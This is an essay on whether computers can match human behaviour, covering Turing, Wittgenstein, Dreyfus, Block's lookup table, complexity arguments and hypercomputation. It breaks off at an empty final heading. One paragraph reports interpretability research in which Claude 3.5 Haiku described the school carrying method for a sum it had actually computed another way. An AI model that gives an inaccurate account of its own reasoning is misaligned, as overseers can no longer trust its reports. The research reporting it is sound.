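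At one reply every two seconds, the observer would see about 16 billion replies in a thousand years. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, so he would have seen the replies to fewer than two in every million. The number of possible programs is a bigger problem than the lack of data. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, the store can hold any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs, a number with 302 digits. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 binary digits of information, so if the replies are well scrambled, about twenty of them should be enough to rule out nearly every wrong program. The observer would soon have the evidence he needs, but he could never test all the candidates against it, which is much the same reason that modern ciphers are secure.

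This challenge has become known as Turing's wager, and some people extend it to the brain. They argue that a brain is far more complicated than a program of 1,000 units, so nobody will work out a detailed mathematical model of one in any reasonable time. Turing's example only weakly supports this. His observer could see only the program's replies, whereas neuroscientists can look inside the skull and record from the cells. Turing also presumably designed his program to scramble its input, whereas people behave much more regularly. If you ask a stranger for the time, you can predict the reply fairly well without knowing anything about his neurons.

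### Following a rule and fitting one

A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars to that side, and the resulting curve keeps her upright. For a steady turn, the physics is roughly

1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²,

where *r* is the radius of the curve, θ is the angle at which she leans, *v* is her speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used this example in the 1950s. He pointed out that cyclists do not know the rule, and that knowing it would not help anybody learn to ride.

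In a 1970 paper on linguistics, Willard Van Orman Quine drew a general distinction between behaviour that fits a rule, which the rule describes correctly, and behaviour guided by a rule, which is possible only if the person knows the rule and can state it. His main example was grammar, where two sets of quite different rules may allow exactly the same English sentences, so that everything English speakers say fits both. Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky held that one of the two could still be the grammar that speakers unconsciously use. Quine asked what evidence, beyond the fit, could show which one.

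Any finite record of behaviour fits more than one rule. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write down the even numbers. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier numbers fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit a rule for adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 afterwards. Similarly, the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2*n*, but they also fit 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), which gives 34 as the next number.

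Giving the pupil a further rule for interpreting the first would not be enough, because he could misunderstand that one as well and would need another. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. At some point, a person who has had the training follows the rule without interpreting it.

Computers avoid the same regress in a similar way. A universal Turing machine looks up the table of the machine it is imitating, but not its own. Its builders have made it so that its behaviour fits its own table, just as the behaviour of Turing's wheel fits the table that describes it. So the regress is no objection to the idea that a person could be a computer. A separate question is whether even a universal machine really follows the rules on its tape. Wittgenstein connected following a rule with being open to correction, and he once remarked,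 in a note that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". A clerk who skips a line has made a mistake by his own standards, whereas a machine with a broken part has only behaved differently.

Whether a computer could match human behaviour depends only on whether that behaviour fits something a Turing machine can compute. Computationalists need to show more, because they think the brain actually carries out certain computations, and behaviour can fit a computation that the brain doesn't carry out. So if people turn out not to be guided by rules, that would count against some versions of computationalism, but a machine might still match their behaviour.

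### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most sustained case that rules cannot capture what people do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the artificial intelligence programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to rules that programmers had written. As Churchland and Churchland summarise his complaint, the programs lacked the enormous stock of background knowledge that everyone has and hardly anyone can put into words, and the common sense to draw on the relevant part of it as circumstances change. Dreyfus left open the possibility that some artificial system might think, but denied that it could do so by manipulating symbols according to rules.

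In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that people use rules mainly while they are learning. A learner driver is told to change gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, usually without being aware of deciding anything. To test whether experts might be reasoning too quickly to notice, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding should have ruined his play if it depended on working through rules consciously.

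The experiment does not exclude rules that operate unconsciously. Dreyfus thought that people who believed in such rules had to produce them, and that they kept failing to. When engineers interviewed experts to write down their rules, the experts offered textbook principles and then a string of exceptions. Dreyfus took this as a sign that they were remembering how they had once learned rather than describing how they now worked. He also pointed out that the planets do not solve the equations that describe their orbits. A physicist's description of a skilled body would not be a set of rules for the skill, just as Polanyi's formula is not a set of rules for cycling.

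For some years the practical evidence favoured him. The Churchlands report that when he first published, most researchers expected larger machines and better programs to fix the problem. By the early 1980s progress was slowing. Programs needed huge stores of facts and had to find the few relevant ones in time to use them. The more facts a program had, the longer this took. Searching everything was too slow, and the shortcuts for guessing what was relevant did poorly.

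Turing had already granted much of what Dreyfus says about people. If no set of precepts covers traffic lights, it is unsurprising that none covers chess or conversation. Dreyfus added that a programmer therefore cannot build a skilled machine by writing the precepts down, and he seems to have been right about the programs of his day. But he shared an assumption with his opponents. Copeland points out that Dreyfus wrote, in a later edition of his book, that a universal Turing machine can in principle reproduce any process that can be formalised as instructions for manipulating discrete elements. The oracle machine is also a counterexample to this claim.

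### What trained networks show

The Churchlands thought that researchers should imitate the brain more closely, and recommended artificial neural networks. These consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. If the signals are 0.9 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. In one common design, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

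Nobody gives a neural network a rule for each situation it will meet. But every step it takes is arithmetic that a clerk could do with a pencil, to the same number of decimal places as the computer, throwing a die wherever the program calls for a random choice. The Church–Turing thesis therefore applies, without fallacy, to networks that run on digital computers. Such networks now hold conversations on almost any subject and draw on background knowledge that no programmer spelled out. They are a counterexample to the idea that a computer cannot have an ability that nobody can put into rules of conduct.

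How much this damages Dreyfus's argument depends on what he meant by symbol manipulation. Digits are symbols, and a computer running a network only manipulates them by fixed rules. If his claim covered that kind of manipulation, he was wrong about what it can produce, at least as far as performance goes. If he meant only symbols that stand for facts, and rules that a person could use as advice, then the success of networks supports him, because it took a different method to get machines to do what he said the old programs could not.

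In 1988, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart still questioned whether neural networks would generalise as people do. Any set of training examples fits many patterns, just as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can be continued by many rules, and a network might learn a pattern that no person would. They thought it might need something like a human body and human needs to generalise in a human way. Language models have no bodies, but they learn from a huge amount of human writing, and much of the time they do generalise as a person would.

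A network's behaviour can fit a law even if the network hasn't learned the law in a form it can use for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues took the type of network used in language models and trained it on the orbits of simulated planets. It learned to predict the orbits accurately, in line with Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which someone who had grasped Newton's law could work out, but it did badly. The formulas they found to match its force predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

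A network can also state a rule that it does not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. That rule fits the answer, but the researchers found that the model had not used it. So being able to state a rule that fits one's behaviour is not enough to show that the rule guided it.

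People make similar mistakes about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. It is therefore risky to conclude that people follow the rules they say they follow, and equally risky for Dreyfus to conclude that experts' brains use no rules just because the experts are not aware of any.

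## What finite behaviour makes easy and what cost makes hard

A finite list of questions and answers is computable even if no rule connects them, because a program can store the list and look up each answer. This works even for finite parts of functions that are not computable as a whole. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. But the right answers for the first million programs form a string of a million 0s and 1s, and some program prints that string, even if we never find out which one.

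### A lookup table for a human life

A human life is finite too, so the same trick works for people once their inputs and outputs are discrete. Recording engineers make sound discrete by measuring it 44,100 times a second and rounding each measurement to one of 65,536 levels, and most listeners can't tell the result from the original. One could treat sights and movements in much the same way. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for everything two people would exchange before one concluded that the other was conscious. Spread over a hundred years, that would be about 30 billion bits a second.

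In principle, a table could list every possible history of such an exchange, with the person's next action beside each one. It would have to list whole histories because the right reply to "Why?" depends on what came before. The table would be finite, so a Turing machine could use it. Aaronson concludes that any fundamental obstacle to computers passing Turing's test does not come from computability theory.

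The physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that mathematicians can do something computers cannot, replied to this problem that a computer could equally well contain lists of false theorems, and that the odds against its having the right ones by chance are enormous. Aaronson finds the reply unsatisfying. Penrose had claimed that people succeed at a task where computers fail, but a computer with the right table succeeds at it too. If we have to look inside the machine to decide whether its success counts, we are no longer asking what computers can do.

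### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that we do have to look inside a machine to judge whether it is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent just means being disposed to reply sensibly to whatever people say. Suppose that programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the present one has and types the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

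So two systems can behave identically even though one works out its replies and the other only plays them back. Block concluded only that some internal structures do not produce intelligence, not that intelligence needs a particular one. Virginia Savova and Leonid Peshkin objected in 2007 that nobody could write the table in advance, because sensible replies depend on a changing world. A table written last year would not contain yesterday's football results. Its programmers might have guessed them correctly, but relying on such luck makes the machine even less realistic.

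Block's argument may not apply to Turing's own view. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Turing never equated intelligence with behaviour. In 1948 Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. In a 1952 radio discussion, Max Newman took Turing's test to forbid going "behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method, but to require correct answers "found reasonably quickly", and Turing agreed. Newman also pointed out that it would be easy to program the Manchester computer to play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that time was the real technical difficulty, though he took some comfort from the fact that brains manage in a reasonable time.

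### How big the table would be

Suppose that the interrogator sends a single message of 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, in an alphabet of 30 symbols. There are 30 possibilities for each character, so the number of possible messages is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom contained another universe of the same size, and each atom in those universes contained another, and so on, there would first be enough atoms for every message at the nineteenth level.

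Most of these messages are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave far too many. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, which implies that about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, messages of this length read like English. Aaronson cites an upper limit from cosmology of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process. A complete table of that size could cover messages of up to about 80 characters, the length of a short sentence.

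This means we do not have to worry that a good conversationalist might be one of Block's machines. But it does not refute Block, who needed only a machine we can coherently imagine.

### Levesque's summation room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque used a task much simpler than conversation to examine what must produce the behaviour if a table cannot. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person uses the book to find their sum.

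One possible book is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The reader uses the first number on the sheet to find the chapter and the second to find the section, continuing until the twentieth leads to the answer. Someone using this book would produce correct sums without adding. But the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though the question fits on one page. A partial table would be no help, because one with 10²⁰ of the answers would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen sheet.

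The other book is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table that gives the sum of any two digits, and instructions for using it to add one more digit to a running total. The reader adds up the right-hand column this way, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats. Levesque says a person who learns this book has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and does not know that the marks stand for numbers.

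A method between these two uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10²⁰ entries, which in 2009 was about the limit of what anyone could build. Levesque counts this as addition too, because the person still combines the twenty numbers step by step, in effect adding in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would give the answer in one step, and the person would not be adding.

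He infers that once a task is too big for a table, the only way to do it is to take the input apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. For sums, he thinks we would call any such procedure addition, however strange it looked. He then argues, against Searle's Chinese room, that faking an unlimited conversation in Chinese, a far more complicated task, is even less plausible.

The first part of this inference is strong. A short program that gives the right output for 10²⁰⁰ inputs must exploit some regularity that connects them, but it is less clear that it must exploit the one we would use. Claude 3.5 Haiku works out sums by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which is not the school method. A program may also be right about the usual cases and wrong about unusual ones. In tests, some language models made more mistakes as the numbers got longer, though they sometimes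 did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Such a model is too small to contain a table, and its errors are too erratic for it to be following the pamphlet. With conversation it is even harder to say which methods would count as genuine, because there is no pamphlet to compare them with.

### Why Aaronson thinks cost matters to philosophy

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling their length quadruples the work. A table of replies to messages of *n* characters needs 30ⁿ entries, so doubling the message length squares the number of entries. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of *n* (polynomial growth), and inefficient if they grow exponentially,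 as with the table. Aaronson compares the gap to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

He argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to what is computable and too little to what is efficiently computable. Since the table exists mathematically, nobody can say that passing Turing's test is simply impossible for a computer. A sceptic must either argue, with Searle, that passing would not be enough for understanding, or make a claim about the resources a program needs, for example that every program able to pass needs time, memory or length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. If this were true, no computer that fits into the universe could imitate a person for long.

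Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and no prospect of a proof. Mathematicians have not even proved that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently cannot be solved efficiently. The brain seems to be evidence against the claim, since it holds conversations using around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. People also show no sign of being good at the problems that complexity theorists consider hard, which weakens the reply that the brain is not a computer and may do efficiently what would take computers enormous resources. Factoring large numbers, for instance, is even harder for us than for ordinary computers.

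Aaronson suggests two reasons people might still be hard to imitate. Writing poetry might be so different from the problems mathematicians have classified that being good at one would not help with the other. Or people might be unusually good at special cases with an overall pattern. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons will not fit into 1,000 holes with one to a hole, but the standard programs of 2011, given the problem as a logical formula, tried one arrangement after another. A sceptic who relies on such examples has to explain why no efficient program could ever detect the pattern, and the failure of one period's programs is poor evidence that none could.

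One objection is that growth rates describe problems of unlimited size, whereas conversations are finite. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is hopeless in practice, but this counts as a constant in the theory because the board never grows. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ does not, although the second would be much faster for any realistic *n*. Aaronson answers that such cases have turned out to be rare, so growth rates usually do predict running time in practice, though he admits that this success needs explaining. He also grants that it may make no sense to extend Turing's test to arbitrarily long conversations. The objection doesn't affect the lookup table, because one can just count the entries. It has more force against general claims about every possible program.

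Some of Searle's critics say that a compact program would understand what it said, while a giant lookup table that gives the same replies would not, because only the program would need concepts and the ability to reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to use a program's efficiency as the test of whether it has a mind.

### Limits on the brain and on simulating it

Cognitive scientists apply a similar limit to people. According to the tractable cognition thesis, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* credits to Marcello Frixione and Iris van Rooij, people have only those mental capacities that they can exercise in a realistic time with the resources they have. A theory must therefore be wrong, or at least incomplete, if it requires the brain to solve a problem that would take more time or resources than any brain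 has.

It is not obvious where to draw the line between feasible and infeasible computations. In 2008 van Rooij argued that requiring polynomial time is too strict, because a problem can be exponentially hard in general but easy in the cases that people meet. For example, if a method takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *k* is the number of goals a person is weighing and *n* is the number of facts, then five goals and a thousand facts take 32,000 steps. The exponential part is manageable while *k* stays small. If the thesis is right and a computer can run the brain's methods with similar resources, then a feasible program for human behaviour exists. But the thesis does not imply that a computer can run those methods that efficiently.

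Hubert Dreyfus thought that simulating the brain's physics might be too expensive for any computer. He relied on a limit that the mathematician and biophysicist Hans Bremermann had published in 1962. By *E* = *mc*², a gram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10¹³ joules. Quantum mechanics relates energy to the rate at which a system can change, and dividing by Planck's constant *h* gives

*mc*²/*h* ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram.

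Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ and calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than 10⁹³ bits. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus granted for the sake of argument that the brain obeys physical laws that scientists could write as equations, but replied that those same laws might rule out the enormous calculations needed to solve the equations.

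Bremermann's limit rules out searching a table with 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries one by one. It is a weaker objection to simulation, because the brain is made of matter and must obey the limit too. Dreyfus needs the further claim that simulating a brain takes vastly more processing than the brain itself does. This is very plausible for an exact simulation on an ordinary computer. An exact quantum description of *n* particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 310 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹³, already more than the Earth-sized computer could process, and a brain has around 10²⁶ atoms.

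But nobody proposes to calculate a brain's behaviour that way. If a simulation only had to update each of 10¹⁴ connections a thousand times a second, it would need 10¹⁷ updates a second, and the largest supercomputers already perform more operations than that. Real connections may need many operations per update, or chemical detail that such a model omits, and either would require more computation. How much more depends on how much of the physics affects what people do, which we can't work out from Bremermann's limit.

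### Whether a machine could learn to be human-like from examples

A program might pass Turing's test efficiently yet be impossible to find in practice, because the search would take exponential resources. Aaronson credits this suggestion to the mathematician Gil Kalai. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that, under certain conditions, complexity can also make it impossible in principle to explain something in terms of its physical parts, even if it consists only of those parts.

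Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went further and announced a proof that producing human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable. They accept that cognition is computation, so they do not deny that a suitable program exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program *A* of limited size such that

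Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like in every situation, Dr. Ingenia's program has to produce a human-like one slightly more than 1% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

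The proof shows that if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for this, she could also solve a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Hirahara's problem starts with sample inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every output perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true. Dr. Ingenia could run her method on some of the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat guessing, the first alternative would be true, and if repeated attempts failed, the second almost certainly would be. Since an efficient solution is impossible (assuming a widely believed conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP), she cannot have such a method.

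Turing's challenge with the sixteen-figure numbers illustrates why Hirahara's problem is hard. The output of a short program, like that of a cipher, can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it was produced.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy", whose resemblance to people breaks down under rigorous testing. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that they proved a different claim, because their proof needs a learning method that works for any source of data that can be sampled efficiently, including sources that behave like ciphers. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works for human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore work for human behaviour but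 fail on ciphers, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Hirahara's problem.

Guerzhoy shows the mistake by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done successfully since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones. The general result, that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples, was already well known.

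A defender could argue that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary because people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, learning may be much easier when the data include their written steps, but the task is unnatural when the data omit them. Nobody expects a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has never seen, and a person without the key can't predict them either.

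Guerzhoy's objection seems to me to be decisive against the proof as it stands.

It also helps explain why the conclusion fits existing systems so badly. Almost any string of characters is a senseless reply to a given question, so a language model that usually answers sensibly does far better than chance. Yet Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's standard of doing slightly better than chance. They could correctly answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that success at today's sizes does not guarantee success later, but the same is true of the photographs.

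Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that human-like behaviour can be learned efficiently. Whether it can depends on the behaviour's regularities and on whether engineers can find learning methods suited to them. Children learn it within a few years, but they start with brains that evolution has already shaped for the task.

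## Whether the brain does something no Turing machine can

A lookup table could hold all of a person's replies over a lifetime, whatever went on in that person's brain, so no discovery about the brain could show that the replies are uncomputable. But if brains relied on a process that no Turing machine can carry out, a computer could not simulate them step by step, and a program small enough to build might have no substitute for that process.

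### Two theses about physical systems

People who argue that the brain must be computable often appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis. Piccinini points out that this name covers two claims. The modest thesis is that physical devices that compute yield only computable functions. It is true if and only if hypercomputers, devices that calculate functions no Turing machine can, are physically impossible. The bold thesis extends this claim to all physical systems, including those that don't compute.

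The modest thesis is plausible, since there is little evidence that anyone could build a hypercomputer. It implies that if the brain computes, it computes only what a Turing machine could. But it leaves open whether the brain is a computing device at all, as it does for the weather and the solar system. The bold thesis does cover the brain, but it applies equally to stomachs and thunderstorms, so it cannot give computationalists the explanation they want of what is special about minds.

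The bold thesis might help someone who only wants to simulate a brain, but it is hard to state in a form that is true. A genuinely random process is a counterexample, because no program can generate its outcomes. Physicists also describe nature with continuous quantities, whereas a Turing machine handles strings of symbols. One repair is to claim only that a Turing machine can calculate a system's later state to any desired accuracy, given an accurate enough description of its present state. Whether this is true depends on the laws of physics. According to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, and some versions may be true while others are false.

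Quantum mechanics is a less promising source of uncomputability than it may appear, because a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities for a finite collection of two-state particles, given enough time. The same paper mentions a widely held conjecture that quantum devices can efficiently compute some things that Turing machines can compute only inefficiently. So if quantum effects matter to thought, a simulation might be far slower, but those effects would not make it impossible.

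A computer can simulate a brain if it can calculate the processes that affect what people do accurately enough to reproduce those effects. This could be possible even if the bold thesis as a whole is false. Sceptics have therefore looked for a specific property of brains that makes simulation impossible.

### Continuity

A digital computer jumps between separate states, while the signals in a nerve cell vary smoothly. Turing accepted in 1950 that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error about the size of an impulse entering a nerve cell could make a large difference to the impulse leaving it.

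He replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine of the time that represented numbers by smoothly varying quantities. Some of these machines typed their answers, so they could have played the imitation game. A digital computer could not predict exactly what an analyser would type when asked for the value of π, but it could give the right sort of answer. Turing suggested that it choose at random between five values, using probabilities that he made up for the purpose:

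| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

An interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the computer from the analyser, because the computer makes errors of the right size, unlike a program that always typed 3.1416.

Someone who wants to simulate the brain itself, and not just a person's conversation, has to round off its voltages and chemical concentrations, and needs a reason to think that the lost digits do not matter. One reason is that the brain is noisy. If the random motion of molecules keeps changing a voltage by one part in a thousand, rounding it to one part in a million adds an error much smaller than the noise. A sceptic can reply either that brains magnify tiny differences or that they somehow use the exact values.

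### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. A simple example is repeatedly multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by ten and dropping the whole-number part. Starting from 0.31415926…, this gives 0.1415926…, then 0.415926…. Each step brings the next digit to the front. If you know the starting number to ten decimal places, you can predict ten steps and no more. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately gains you only three more steps.

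Nothing in this example is uncomputable. If the starting number is computable, a program can calculate every later step. Predictions eventually fail because we know only some of the starting number's digits. Someone who doesn't know the digits can imitate the system, though, because a program that picks digits at random will usually produce a sequence that looks just like the real one.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, applies this distinction to people. He grants that brains may be chaotic, at least when someone faces a hard choice with little information. In that case, nobody could build a model guaranteed to make every choice he would make. But a model could still be a representative example of a human-level mind, much as weather models generate realistic weather for days they cannot forecast.

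Simon adds that artificial neural networks present the same difficulty. If you know a network's weights only approximately, your copy may soon make different decisions from the original, even though the original runs on an ordinary computer. So a system's sensitivity to small differences is not evidence that it does something a computer cannot.

Chaos is more of a problem for someone who hopes to have her own brain copied, because the copy would gradually start making different choices from hers. But if her brain is that sensitive, a slight disturbance she never noticed would also have changed her own choices.

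### Randomness

Random events are a clearer exception to the bold thesis. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, take radioactive decay as evidence that nature contains something uncomputable. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* lists indeterminacy among the features that give a system more expressive power than a Turing machine. If that were right, a brain might use chance to do something no Turing machine can do.

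In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and a colleague worked out how much chance can add to what a machine can compute. Their machine takes its input from a device that prints 1 with a fixed probability *p* and 0 otherwise, each time independently of what came before. They asked which sets of symbols such a machine can list, using two definitions of listing. The first requires a nonzero probability that the machine prints exactly the members of the set. The second requires it to print each member with a probability above ½ and each non-member with a probability of ½ or less.

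They proved that the two definitions pick out the same sets. These are also the sets that a machine without any randomness could list if it had the binary digits of *p* on its tape. Everything therefore depends on *p*:

- If *p* is a computable number, meaning that a program can generate its digits, the random machine can list nothing that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. A fair coin, with *p* = ½, falls under this case.
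- If *p* is not computable, the random machine can list some sets that no ordinary Turing machine can.

Ord and Kieu (2018), in *Using biased coins as oracles*, explain why a fair coin does not let a machine calculate any additional functions. An ordinary machine can follow both outcomes of every toss and add up the probabilities of the branches that give the same output. It stops when the total for one output passes ½, because that is the output the coin-tossing machine would most probably give.

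In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, Phillips objects that the theorem looks like nonsense, because an endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable. He is right about the series, but the coin produces a different one on every run, whereas the theorem concerns a definite set that someone could use the machine to learn about. A brain with a source of chance could likewise do things that no program would have predicted, without being able to solve any problem that programs cannot.

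The condition on *p* matters because nearly all real numbers are uncomputable. If a nerve cell releases a chemical signal with some exact probability, there is no reason to expect that probability to be computable. Ord and Kieu also show that the coin's bias can vary at random from toss to toss, provided that its long-run average is fixed and uncomputable.

A rounded probability is enough, however, to match what people do. If a program rounds every probability to 100 binary digits, a choice can turn out differently only if the random number that decides it falls between the true probability and the rounded one, a gap of less than 10⁻³⁰. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ connections made a thousand random choices a second for a hundred years, the brain would make about 3 × 10²⁶ choices. The chance that rounding would change even one of them is about 1 in 4,000.

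### Oracles and exact real numbers

Copeland also uses Turing's oracle machine, which has a black box that can determine whether any given program halts, to show that mechanism does not imply computability. A person could be a purely physical system and still work like an oracle machine. This is a sound point about what is conceivable, but it leaves open whether any physical process could act as the oracle.

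*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) objects that Copeland and others limit the Church–Turing thesis to human calculation only so that hypercomputers would not refute it. Turing's analysis of a human clerk is a better reason for the limit, and renaming the thesis would not settle what physical devices can do anyway. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes the opposite mistake when it uses the thesis to explain why nobody has shown that a hypercomputer can be physically built, because a thesis about human calculation cannot rule out a device. The failure of every proposal so far is better evidence against hypercomputers, though it is not conclusive.

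Some designs for hypercomputers need very unusual physical conditions. One uses a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a solution of Einstein's equations in which an observer could learn the outcome of an endless computation within a finite time. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have access to anything of the kind. Penrose expects a future theory of quantum gravity to reveal an uncomputable process in the brain, but he bases this expectation on a logical argument from Gödel's theorem.

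The computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied a more brain-like model, neural networks in which signals can travel in loops. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) explains that the computing power of these networks depends on their weights. If the weights are whole numbers, a network is essentially a machine with finitely many states and no tape, like Turing's wheel. If they are fractions, it can imitate any Turing machine. If they can be any real numbers, it can also compute functions that no Turing machine can.

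The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. Let *r* be the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. A network with *r* as one of its weights could read the digits by doubling *r*, noting whether the result has reached 1, subtracting 1 if it has, and repeating. It could then look up whether any program halts, so the weight would in effect be an oracle. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Siegelmann and Sontag suggested that no reasonable analog device could be more powerful than such networks.

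But reading the *n*th binary digit of a weight requires the weight to be accurate to about one part in 2ⁿ. A component accurate to one part in a million stores only about 20 digits, and a programmer who knew the 20 answers they encode could write them into an ordinary program. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that any fixed limit on the precision of a network's states reduces it to a machine with finitely many states. *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, which considers whether these networks could model the mind, acknowledges that noise limits the precision of analog hardware too.

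Perfect precision would not be enough either, because a connection whose strength grew by chance would hold an arbitrary number. That number would almost certainly be uncomputable, but its digits would not be the answers to the halting problem or to any other question an animal might need to ask. The theory therefore requires a noise-free brain with the right infinite string of digits built in, and nobody has suggested how evolution could have put those digits there.

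### Whether nobody could ever obtain the model

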